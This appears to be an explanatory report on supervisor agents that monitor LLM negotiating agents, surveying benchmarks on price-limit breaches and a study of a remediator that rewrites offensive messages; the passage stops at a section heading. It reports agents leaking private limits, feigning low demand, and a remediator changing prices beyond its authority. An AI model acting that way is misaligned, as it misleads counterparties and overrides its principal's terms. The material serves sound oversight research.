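# Supervisor agents for LLM negotiators: monitoring, correction and escalation to a person

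## Negotiating agents, their guidelines and the supervisor

A negotiator agent is a language-model agent that exchanges messages and offers on behalf of a buyer or seller. The person or company it acts for is its principal. Its guidelines are its configured instructions on how far it may go on price, what it may disclose, what tone to take, and when to stop and ask. Models do not always follow their instructions, and lapses are a particular problem in bargaining because the other side reads every message and can use it immediately.

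A supervisor is a second agent, or a plain program, that monitors negotiator agents and can intervene when one departs from its guidelines. In the fullest version, the supervisor tells the agent what to change and calls in a person if that fails. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole sequence on negotiators, so the evidence comes from systems that implement part of it.

### How a turn works

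Each turn in a negotiation is a call to a language model. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), a benchmark of more than 110 simulated buying and selling tasks, gives one of the clearer specifications of how this works. The buyer's model receives its private information (budget and preferences), a product description, some market context and the dialogue so far, then writes a message in ordinary language that contains a price. A parser extracts the price, the message joins the shared history, and the seller's model does the same using its own private information. The two sides reach a deal when they propose the same price; otherwise the talks continue until the rounds run out.

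A party's reservation price is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept (the seller's floor). The range between the seller's floor and the buyer's maximum is the bargaining zone. If the floor is above the maximum, no price suits both. In AgenticPay, each agent's reservation price is in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation begins, along with an order to keep the price confidential. The model needs the price to bargain, so the confidential number is part of the text it uses to write its messages.

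*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used an older model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but prints much of the prompt. The prompt gives the seller's agent an identity, an objective (the highest possible price) and a minimum acceptable price that it must never undercut. It repeats over several sentences that this minimum is absolute, because agents in earlier runs sometimes treated it as a target. The agent must write its strategy in parentheses and then its message, which may only be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer or an end to the talks. Ordinary code removes the strategy and forwards the message. Even this simple set-up therefore has a private channel, a public channel and a program between the two agents, and that program is the natural place to put a supervisor.

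### Where agents bargain in 2026

Procurement seems to be furthest along in using negotiating agents. Pactum, which sells negotiating software to buyers, claims in *Can AI Negotiate* that its agents run up to 10,000 supplier negotiations at once, within guardrails that the customer's team sets beforehand, and hand over to a person when a case needs human judgement. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, an article from MIT's logistics centre (CTL), reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval.

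Other systems are still being tested. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, a marketplace that students built for iTradeNetwork, a trading platform for perishable food. Its agents reached agreement in more than 90% of 182,812 simulations, and a person approves each deal. A planned pilot with live growers and buyers had not started as of August 2026. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a consumer's personal agent dealing with a hotel's agent, which has so far been done only as a demonstration.

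In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their answers became the system prompts of 69 agents. In a week, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human sign-off at any point. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's more controlled sequel, staff in six offices sent agents to trade books.

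### Hard limits and soft guidelines

A hard limit is a guideline that a program can check exactly, such as a maximum price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a theoretical paper on pricing, lists typical ones: a seller may cap discounts or forbid the use of certain data, and a buyer may set a spending cap. A soft guideline is one that takes judgement to check, such as "do not mislead" or "stay courteous". One Project Deal participant gave his agent a soft guideline when he asked it to come across as nice and "not a haggler".

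Many guidelines fall between the two. Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, set out a framework for business negotiation with human approval (the GAIA benchmark, a test set for general assistants, is unrelated). Their procurement agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and must escalate if the supplier asks for $62,000. Checking these limits takes only arithmetic. But the agent may also say "We're exploring options" and may not say "We commit to ordering 500 units by Friday", so the check must also recognise a commitment however it is worded.

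A departure is an act or message that breaks the guidelines, but an agent can make a bad deal without one. In Project Deal, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, sold a broken folding bike for $65. An agent running on the much smaller Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If $38 was above the owner's minimum price, a supervisor checking whether the agent followed its guidelines would have found no departure to report.

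### The supervisor's loop

For each message, the supervisor reads what it has access to, compares it with the guidelines, and picks an intervention.

Designs differ considerably in what the supervisor can see. At a minimum, it sees the messages and offers. It also needs the private instructions to know that an offer of $590 is fine and one of $610 is a breach. Some designs add the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The strategy in parentheses that Deng and colleagues ask for is an early form of this. If a seller's agent writes that another buyer has offered $590, the message alone does not show whether this is true. A line of reasoning such as "invent a rival offer" would reveal the lie, but only if the model writes its intentions down.

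Code can check a message against hard limits, for example by parsing the price and comparing it with the cap. Soft guidelines need a model as judge, a second language model that receives the guideline, the history and the message, and decides whether the message breaks the guideline. Most realistic cases need both. In the GAIA framework, a draft that promises 200 units by March 15 is checked for whether it creates a binding commitment and whether the quantity and the date are within the agent's authority. Code can check the quantity and the date, but a person or a model has to judge whether the draft makes a commitment. Zhao and Li warn that a classifier trained on commitment phrases may miss a paraphrase. Their framework is a specification with a plan for testing it, so they give no figure for how often this would happen.

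The supervisor then has six options. It can let the message pass, rewrite it, or block it. It can send a corrective message, which is text to the agent that departed, telling it what to change. It can send an alert, which is text to someone else, such as the other party. Or it can escalate, passing the decision to a higher authority: a person, another model or a fixed rule. (When to call a person is a subject in its own right.)

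What a supervisor can do about a message depends on when it checks it. A pre-execution check tests a message or offer before it reaches the other party or takes effect, which delays every turn, including harmless ones. A supervisor that reads messages after delivery adds no delay, but it can no longer block or rewrite them.

### A laptop with a floor of $520

In an invented example, a seller will accept $520 or more for a used laptop and a buyer will pay at most $600, so the bargaining zone is $80 wide. The seller's agent has come down to $610. The buyer's guidelines forbid its agent to pay more than $600 or to disclose that limit. The buyer's agent is about to write, "I can offer $560. My limit is $600."

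This passes a price check because $560 is below $600. The departure is in the second sentence. Liu and colleagues measure a buyer's gain as the share of the zone that the buyer keeps, here (600 − price) / 80, which is one half at $560. A seller who has read the second sentence has little reason to go below about $595, where the buyer keeps only a sixteenth, so that sentence could cost the buyer about $35.

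| Intervention | What the seller's agent reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Let pass | The offer and the limit | It counters near $595 and waits |
| Corrective message: "Make the offer, leave out the limit" | Nothing yet | The buyer's agent drafts again, the supervisor checks the new draft, and only then does the seller's agent read the offer |
| Rewrite | "I can offer $560." | It counters without knowing the limit |
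| Block | Nothing | The buyer's agent loses the turn, or tries again with no hint of what to change |
| Alert to the buyer | The offer and the limit, unless the supervisor also holds the message | The buyer learns of the slip, and the seller's counter near $595 arrives anyway |
| Escalation to the buyer in person | Nothing until the buyer decides | The buyer cuts the sentence, approves it or changes the limit, while the seller waits and may sell to someone else |

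Rewriting seems to be the simplest fix, but the system has to store the delivered text in the agent's history. If the history keeps the original draft, the agent will go on bargaining as though the seller knew the limit, and may well write "as I said, $600 is the most I can do" on the next turn. A corrective message avoids this problem and leaves the reason for the correction in the agent's context for later turns. However, it requires another model call, and the second draft may be no better. For example, "I can't go past six hundred" would depart from the same guideline.

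Escalating here wastes the buyer's time because the guideline already covers this case. It would be worthwhile if the seller stuck at $610 and the buyer liked this laptop enough to pay more, since only the buyer can raise the limit.

Most of the table no longer applies once the message has been delivered. A corrective message can stop the agent from repeating the figure, but the seller has already read it. The agent could try to retract it by claiming that $600 was never the limit, but that would be a second departure from the guidelines if they also say "do not mislead".

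### Whom the supervisor serves

The laptop example assumed that the supervisor works for the buyer. It reads the buyer's guidelines and drafts and the seller's incoming messages, and it protects only the buyer. It would have no reason to stop the buyer's agent from lying about a cheaper laptop elsewhere unless the buyer's guidelines ruled that out. Even the companies that build the models have not settled how much an agent owes the other side. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how an agent can press its client's case and still respect the counterparty.

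A supervisor could instead serve both parties, and then it probably needs both sets of guidelines, including both reservation prices. Either side may not want to show the other its limit, as Cognizant notes of the hotel and its guest. A seller who learns the buyer's limit of $600 can hold out for $599 and take nearly all of the $80 between the two limits, and a buyer who learns the seller's limit of $520 can do the same by holding out for $521.

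The supervisor can also reveal the two sides' limits without quoting them. If it tells the seller's agent that asking $610 is a wasted turn, the seller learns that the buyer's limit is below $610. If it urges two deadlocked agents to carry on, both can infer that a deal is possible. NegotiateAI reveals this by design. Its matching algorithm compares the two sides' terms on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only where they overlap, so any agent in a negotiation can infer that a deal is possible.

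Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) deals with the problem by calculating the price in plain code instead of leaving it to the language models. The arbiter receives the buyer's ceiling B and the seller's floor S, and sets U to the lower of B and the catalogue price. If S is at most U, the price is (U + S) / 2, rounded down to the cent. Otherwise there is no agreement. Neither agent receives the other side's figure. With a catalogue price above $600, the laptop sells for $560.

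But a buyer who knows the rule can calculate the seller's floor from the price (2 × $560 − $600 = $520). Cognizant acknowledges that the final price can reveal information about the limits. Under a midpoint rule with honest reports, it reveals the other side's exact limit. This hardly matters for one laptop, as the sale is over, but it would matter to a supplier who comes back every quarter. The rule also doesn't guarantee honest reports, since a buyer who declares a limit of $540 instead of $600 pays $530 instead of $560. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter.

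A language model replacing the arbiter would be in an even weaker position. It would have both sides' limits in its context and an instruction to keep them apart, which is the same protection that the buyer's agent was about to breach. It is probably safer to compute every message to one side from that side's guidelines alone, which would effectively split the joint supervisor into two.

A neutral supervisor's assurance also cannot settle every dispute. In Xie's model, verification saves a trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule does little to reassure a buyer who doubts the estimate used in that rule.

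A supervisor may also serve the platform, whose interests may match neither party's. NegotiateAI's top-level agent, the Orchestrator, estimates the expected value of each finished deal, compares it with the other open negotiations, and may hold the deal back if a better one looks likely. In the simulations, it approved 56% of completed agreements. A grower's deal may have been among the other 44% even though the grower's agent followed every guideline.

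### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a supervisor detects departures. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real departures that raise an alarm. In the laptop case, a crude program might flag any message from the buyer's agent that contains "600". It would catch "my limit is $600" but miss the same limit written as "six hundred", which lowers recall. It would also flag a proper final offer of $600, which lowers precision.

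Precision depends on the negotiators as well as on the supervisor. If 20 of 1,000 messages are departures and a supervisor raises 64 alarms, 16 of them correct, its recall is 16/20, or 80%, and its precision is 16/64, or 25%. A person who reviews every alarm would read 48 false alarms to find 16 departures. If the same supervisor, with the same error rates, monitors a negotiator that departs 200 times in 1,000 messages, recall is still 80%, but there are 160 correct alarms and about 39 false ones, so precision rises to about 80%. Precision measured in a test with many departures is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where they are rare.

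## What negotiating agents do without a supervisor

Researchers have let agents bargain without supervision and measured how often they break their guidelines. A 2025 study found that weaker models, at least, often broke simple price limits. In most tests from 2026, strong models rarely break a limit given as a number in their prompt. Weaker models often fail when they have to calculate the limit themselves, and even the strongest have costly habits that don't break any limit.

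### Over budget and below cost

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain over real electronics, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each had instructions to refuse any deal outside its limit. The buyer opened, and the talks ran for up to 30 rounds while GPT-4o extracted the current price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it. Each of the nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, with 50 products and five budgets for each pairing.

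The five budgets were 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any deal breaks at least one agent's limit, so the agents should walk away.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
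| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. No buyer exceeded its budget at the two highest budget levels, but a buyer who can afford the retail price seldom receives an offer above its budget. All the over-budget purchases therefore came from the other three levels, where the rates must be five-thirds of those in the table, or about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for o4-mini.

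Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from the study. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, but the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. Seller agents also sold below cost most often when the buyer had little money. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations at the lowest budget, and o4-mini did so occasionally at that budget but never at any other.

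Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between bargaining skill and a combined index of failures across six of the models. Stronger models generally failed less, but GPT-4o-mini went over budget less often than o3, the best negotiator in the study.

Two other failures can happen while the buyer stays within its budget. The first is paying more than the retail price. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models did this to some degree when their budgets were large, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. In the dialogues the researchers read, the seller often asked for the budget early and the buyer disclosed it. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, even above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. A buyer with $1,200 to spend could pay $1,150 for a $1,000 phone this way and still pass a budget check.

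These disclosures may not have violated the buyer agent's instructions. The study's main text quotes an instruction not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", which leaves the agent some discretion, and the full buyer prompt in the appendix doesn't include that instruction.

The second is deadlock, where the talks reach round 30 with neither a deal nor a refusal. It was most common among weaker models acting as buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Typically the seller had named its lowest price and the buyer kept asking to pay less.

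The newest of the nine models, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so the rates in the table are a poor estimate of what a current negotiator would do.

### Newer models with a stated limit

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 recent models and the older GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model plays 1,800 negotiations against a simulated counterpart. A program chooses the counterpart's prices and decides when it accepts or leaves, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words. The program never agrees to a price beyond the counterpart's limit, so if a deal is bad for the tested agent, that agent has broken its own limit. In a third of the negotiations, no price is within both sides' limits.

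On each turn the agent returns a message, an action (offer, accept or reject) and a price if the action is an offer. The benchmark separates critical violations from procedural ones. In the table below, *p* is the price, *r* the agent's reservation price, *k* the current round and *K* the last round allowed.

| Violation | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Price bounds | Critical | An offer with *p* < *p*<sub>min</sub> or *p* > *p*<sub>max</sub>, the public bounds |
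| Reservation price | Critical | A buyer offers or accepts *p* > *r*; a seller offers or accepts *p* < *r* |
| Invalid action | Critical | An acceptance before any offer exists, an offer without a price, or an acceptance or rejection with one |
| Backtracking | Procedural | A buyer offers less than in its previous offer (*p*<sub>k</sub> < *p*<sub>k−1</sub>); a seller asks for more (*p*<sub>k</sub> > *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) |
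| Turn limit | Procedural | An action after the talks have ended, or with *k* > *K* |
| Format | Procedural | A reply that the program cannot parse; also critical if it leaves no usable action |

The critical violation rate is the share of negotiations with at least one critical violation. An offer beyond the agent's limit counts even if the counterpart rejects it, so this test is stricter than the one by Zhu and colleagues, who counted only completed deals.

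Seven of the 13 models had no critical violations: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini. Gemma 4 31B and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had a rate of 0.06%, or one negotiation each. The rates for the other four were 0.61% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.33% for GLM-5.1, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus. In the 600 negotiations without a bargaining zone, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever closed a deal, and it did so once. (Zero violations in 1,800 negotiations is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials.)

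Here too, better bargaining did not mean better compliance. GLM-5.1 captured the second-largest share of the bargaining zone, yet it went beyond its reservation price in some negotiations where no deal was possible. None of those negotiations ended in a deal, so a supervisor that checked only signed contracts would have missed every breach. GPT-4o-mini had no breaches but closed only 52% of the possible deals.

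### Limits that the agent must calculate

GPT-4o-mini does much worse when nobody gives it the limit as a number. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Customer demand *D* averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The profits are:

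- seller: *T* − 30*q*
- buyer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*, where E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units that the buyer can expect to sell

Both agents were instructed to reject any contract with a negative profit, but their prompts did not include the highest or lowest acceptable payment. The seller's agent can calculate its minimum with one multiplication, while the buyer's agent has to allow for uncertain demand when calculating its maximum, which is easy to get wrong.

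Suppose demand averages 80 units, and the seller offers 80 units for $4,700. An agent that multiplies 80 by the $60 resale price calculates revenue of $4,800 and a profit of $100. But demand varies, and will often fall short of 80. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units, the buyer can expect to sell about 76 units for about $4,561 and lose about $139.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them, and 6.5% of the resulting contracts (138) lost money for at least one party. The share of loss-making contracts was 0.0% for the three flagship models, 0.6% for the mid-tier ones and 19.2% for the three baseline models. Among the baseline models, it was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that reasons before it answers.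 In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. The agents' messages in these cases still sounded confident, so a supervisor could have learned little from their tone.

The same model went over a stated budget in 0.36% of negotiations in the study by Zhu and colleagues, never broke a stated limit in TERMS-Bench, and signed a money-losing contract in more than a third of cases here. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed in an extension of their benchmark, where a merchant's profit depends on resale value, fulfilment cost, overheads and lot size. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation seems to be that the agent was told its limit in the first two and had to work it out in the others. A principal could probably avoid many of these losses by having a program calculate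 the highest acceptable payment for each quantity and giving the agent those figures.

Liang and Xu conclude that an instruction in the prompt is enough for mid-tier and flagship models and that weaker ones need an automatic profit check, but their data give some reason to check the strong models too. When flagship models from different providers bargained with each other, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. If negotiations between copies of the same flagship model are included, the rate is three in 2,160, or about 0.14%. At that rate, about 14 of the 10,000 negotiations that Pactum claims to run at once would end in a loss for one side.

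Other results are much worse. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), where one seller deals with several buyers, frontier models sold below cost in up to 38.3% of 256 episodes. An open model with 30 billion parameters did so 7.5% of the time before training for the task and 0.0% afterwards. This setting may be harder than TERMS-Bench because the seller has to keep track of several buyers, but the result shows that a generally capable model will not necessarily respect its price floor. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of 162 contract negotiations ended in agreement, and agents accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time.

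Given these figures, it seems unwise to leave out a profit or price check for any model. Such a check takes a few lines of code and adds almost no delay.

### What it takes to detect a departure

The most useful way for a supervisor to sort departures from the guidelines is by the information needed to detect them. The table also includes habits that are departures only if the guidelines prohibit them.

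| What the supervisor needs | Examples | In stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| The offer or action alone | Prices outside public bounds, offers without a price, unreadable replies | Rare |
| The offer and the private limit | Buying over budget, selling below cost, accepting an expected loss | Much rarer in most tests, with large exceptions |
| The wording | Disclosing a limit, misleading the other side, making an unauthorised commitment | Unclear |
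| The whole history | Deadlock, abandoned talks, rising prices on repeat orders | Still common, though deadlock is rarer when a deal is possible |

A program can catch some departures by reading only the offer. It doesn't need to see the principal's instructions, so even a neutral platform could run the check. The program also needs the agent's previous offer to catch backtracking, and a public retail price to tell whether the agent is paying above retail.

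Some failures at this level are not caused by the negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which reports on a tournament of different kinds of negotiators, includes a case in which a model produced no usable response in nine attempts. Eight timed out after 90 seconds and the ninth ended in a server error. A corrective message would not help in such a case, so the supervisor should restart the model or contact whoever maintains it.

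**The offer and the private limit.** Stronger models have improved most clearly at keeping their offers within the private limit, and this is also the easiest behavior for a supervisor to check. Because the check is exact, it stays precise even though departures are rare. A false alarm can come only from a wrong limit or a misread offer.

Misread offers do happen, though. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the price per unit in the field for the total payment. A program that read that number as the total would have reported a huge loss for the seller. Hostile buyers can also push a seller's agent past its limit, and tests with cooperative counterparts will understate how often that happens.

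There is little evidence about the wording of agents' messages. TERMS-Bench can flag messages that reveal the agent's reservation price, but it excludes these flags from its critical violation rate because the check may depend on matching strings. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the stronger models did not overpay. They may have disclosed their budgets less often, or they may have disclosed them and then refused the inflated offers that followed.

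Harmful disclosures are also hard to identify. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' turns and found that buyers with low demand signalled this to the seller far more often than buyers with high demand signalled theirs (average rates of 64.7% and 21.9% per negotiation). A seller who believes that demand is low has reason to ask for less, so a supervisor that blocked every disclosure of private information would have hurt the low-demand buyers.

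On average, buyers with high demand pretended it was low 13.8% of the time. The experiment's rules didn't forbid this, but it would depart from a guideline such as "do not mislead". To recognise it, a supervisor needs to know the buyer's true demand as well as see the message. Sellers who conceal a defect pose a similar problem, but their messages may contain no false statements.

A negotiation can go badly even when every step follows the guidelines. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated business for a year. Nearly all their negotiations end in agreement, but no model bargains prices down to the supplier's cost floor. On the benchmark's scale, accepting every opening quote scores 0.50, and the models score between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7). The models also open some negotiations mid-year and never return to them (10.9% of sessions). When they buy the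 same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 pay more than a random reordering of their own earlier prices would predict. A supervisor that sees one order at a time cannot detect this pattern.

A similar drift can happen within a single negotiation. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents in both roles often passed over a better proposal than the one they finally accepted. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with a generous budget tended to accept the first price below it instead of bargaining further, and the average discount fell as the budget rose. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models captured less of the bargaining zone when the counterpart's wording gave honest clues to its attitude, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much. Claude Opus 4.6, the best negotiator overall, was one of the two models that lost the most, about six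 percentage points.

Deadlock has become less of a problem where a deal is possible. Every model in TERMS-Bench except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of such deals. When no deal is possible, some models still keep negotiating until the counterpart or the round limit ends the talks. Repeated small discounts, which caused trouble in an AI-run office shop, are another problem, because each one can look reasonable by itself.

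A principal can make some of these patterns easier to catch by setting hard limits, such as "never pay more than the list price", "stop after five rounds without movement" or "ask before paying more than last time". To check these limits, the supervisor has to keep a record of earlier offers and orders. The limits also remove some flexibility, since a supplier whose own costs have risen may have a good reason to charge more than last time.

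## An agent that rewrites messages before they are delivered

A supervisor can repair a rude message by rewriting it before the other party reads it. Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, built an early version in which a third model, the remediator, rewrites one negotiator's messages. The negotiators ran on GPT-3.5, so the results are not a guide to current performance, but the problems with letting a supervisor edit an agent's words remain.

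### Two negotiators and a remediator

Two agents negotiate in Chinese over an industrial product, a house or a salary. On each of its turns, the seller (or job seeker) has a 0.4 probability of receiving five examples of bad conduct, including insults, disregard for the buyer's needs and dishonesty, along with an order to do something similar in strong language and label the result as a violation. The remediator rewrites the message, and only the rewritten version enters the history that both agents read. The other party always behaves normally.

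The remediator rewrites every message that carries the label, about 44% of turns. Some of these messages look harmless, such as one that thanks the buyer for a suggestion and gives $40 as the lowest price. Because the remediator does no detection itself, the experiment tests only rewriting, on misconduct that the researchers ordered. They used Chinese because GPT-3.5 would probably have refused to be offensive in English.

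The remediator's prompt sets four goals: keep the original meaning as far as possible, respect social norms, help the seller get a higher price, and build trust between the parties. It doesn't include the seller's floor, which appears only in the seller's prompt.

### Choosing examples by value impact

The prompt also contains eight worked examples, each with some dialogue, an offending message and a rewrite. Hua and colleagues chose the examples by how negotiations turned out when the remediator used them, a measure they call value impact.

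To test an example *z*, they start a new simulated negotiation and stop it at an offending message *x*<sub>s</sub>. The remediator rewrites this message once without examples, giving *y*<sub>s</sub>, and once with *z* in its prompt, giving *y*′<sub>s</sub>. The agents then finish the negotiation from each version. A finished negotiation *d* gets the score

*R*(*d*) = 0.7 *v*<sub>price</sub> + 0.1 *b*<sub>deal</sub> + 0.1 *δ*<sub>trust</sub> + 0.1 *δ*<sub>business</sub>

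- *v*<sub>price</sub> is the agreed price, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *b*<sub>deal</sub> is 1 if the parties reach a deal and −1 if they don't.
- *δ*<sub>trust</sub> and *δ*<sub>business</sub> are 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether a model judges that trust and the business relationship improved, stayed the same or got worse.

The value of the example at that message is the difference in expected score, and its value impact is the average over a set *D*<sub>s</sub> of such messages:

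*V*<sub>z</sub>(*y*′<sub>s</sub>) = E[*R* | *y*′<sub>s</sub>] − E[*R* | *y*<sub>s</sub>]

Value impact of *z* = (1 / |*D*<sub>s</sub>|) × Σ *V*<sub>z</sub>(*y*′<sub>s</sub>)

Suppose prices can range from $30 to $50. With the example, the negotiation ends with a deal at $42 and trust increases, which scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.62. Without it, the deal is at $38 and nothing else changes, which scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.38. The example therefore adds 0.24 to the score at this message. Because simulations are resource-intensive, the researchers ran each ending only once, so a lucky conversation could make a mediocre example look good.

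Eight good examples don't necessarily make the best set, so a search follows:

1. Draw a random subset of examples from the training dialogues (333 per topic) and rank them by value impact.
2. Take the top eight as the starting set and keep the others, in order, as substitutes.
3. Swap the first example for a substitute and measure the value impact of the whole new set. If it has risen, keep the new set and go on from it to the second example.
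4. Give up on replacing an example after two substitutes in a row fail to improve the set.
5. When there are no sets left to explore, use the best one found.

This skips most combinations and may miss the best. But the search runs only once, since the same eight examples then serve every negotiation.

### Results by topic

Hua and colleagues tested each method on 100 negotiations per topic. The table gives the share that ended in a deal and the average price or salary, with GPT-3.5 as the remediator.

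| Condition | Product sale | House | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 90%, $42.13 | 78%, $646,125 | 90%, $3,487.5 |
| Violations, no rewriting | 74%, $38.14 | 60%, $594,867 | 80%, $3,371.5 |
| Rewriting, no examples | 76%, $40.66 | 66%, $617,580 | 84%, $3,393.0 |
| Eight random examples | 78%, $41.08 | 68%, $620,176 | 86%, $3,457.7 |
| Random examples with a critic's feedback | 77%, $41.18 | 70%, $622,479 | 84%, $3,450.6 |
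| Eight most similar examples | 80%, $41.57 | 76%, $630,479 | 86%, $3,484.5 |
| Eight examples chosen by value impact | 82%, $42.20 | 76%, $640,154 | 90%, $3,506.0 |

Violations reduced the seller's deals across the three topics from 258 to 214. Rewriting with the value impact examples recovered 34 of the 44 lost deals, too many to attribute to chance. The evidence for choosing examples by value impact rather than similarity is weaker. Value impact produced six more deals in 300, which could easily be luck, although its average prices were higher in all three topics.

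A weaker remediator, the small open model Atom-7B-Chat, helped less. With the value impact examples, deal rates were 79%, 71% and 86%. With no examples, the rate for product sales was 72%, slightly below the 74% without any rewriting.

Trust also appeared to improve, for example from 66% to 78% of product sales. GPT-4 judged this from the transcript and was instructed to count gratitude, praise and cooperative language as signs of trust. The transcript includes the rewritten messages, so some of the gain may just reflect the remediator's politeness.

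The paper does not compare results between languages. It mentions testing in Chinese and English settings, but the negotiators' dialogues were in Chinese and it reports no separate figures for English.

### When people can choose

In a small trial within the research team, people chose between their original sentence and the rewritten one. Hua and colleagues say participants preferred the rewrites but give no numbers, citing policy restrictions.

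*SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion system from the same group that translates between an English speaker and a Mandarin speaker and checks for violations of social norms. If a violation seems minor, the system sends a rewrite automatically. If it seems serious, the speaker sees the plain translation and the rewrite in a headset and picks one. In 40 role-played dialogues, speakers chose the rewrite for 56 of 117 serious violations (48%).

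Some of the 117 detected violations were probably false alarms. On a separate test set, the detector had a precision of 81% and a recall of 68%. If precision was the same in the dialogues, about 95 of the violations were real, and speakers rejected the rewrite in roughly four out of ten of those. They had been told to choose the rewrite only if it was more appropriate and kept their meaning, so a supervisor that sent every rewrite automatically would often have sent something the speaker considered worse.

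Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023), in *LLMediator*, had already considered sending rewrites directly in online disputes between people. They decided to let users send the original, the rewrite or an edited version, so that users kept control of what they said. One of their examples shows why that control matters. GPT-4 had instructions to maintain the content of each message, but it left out the sender's decision to end the friendship when it turned "You are the worst friend ever, we are done!" into "As friends, let's discuss this issue and work towards resolving it amicably."

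### When the rewrite changes the price

The remediator in the negotiation experiment changed terms as well as tone. In the full dialogue that Hua and colleagues print, the buyer offers $30 and the seller's agent replies, "Selling at $30 is impossible! Our bottom line is $50!" The remediator turns this into an apology and an offer to sell at $40. The seller's agent asks for $38 on its next turn and settles at $37.

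The first $10 of that concession came from the remediator. The seller may have been bluffing at $50 and happy with $37, but the remediator didn't know the seller's lowest acceptable price. If that had been $45, the remediator, while correcting a breach of manners, would have made an offer below the seller's hard limit.

In another case, the seller's agent asks for at least $45. The researchers show three rewrites of this message, each from a remediator with a different set of examples. One gives a bottom line of $40, one names no price, and one goes back to the starting price of $50. None of them keeps the $45. The examples can even teach this habit, since one of the eight with the highest individual value impact turns a stated minimum of $10 into $40. (The search later replaced it.)

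A supervisor could prevent many of these errors by locking the terms before any rewriting. TERMS-Bench similarly requires the model that words the simulated counterpart's messages to repeat the exact price and add no new information. Code could compare the numbers in a rewrite with those in the original and block the rewrite if they differ, but this would not catch a dropped ultimatum or a new promise. If the price itself is wrong, the supervisor needs a rule for replacing it.

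### Rewriting or a corrective message

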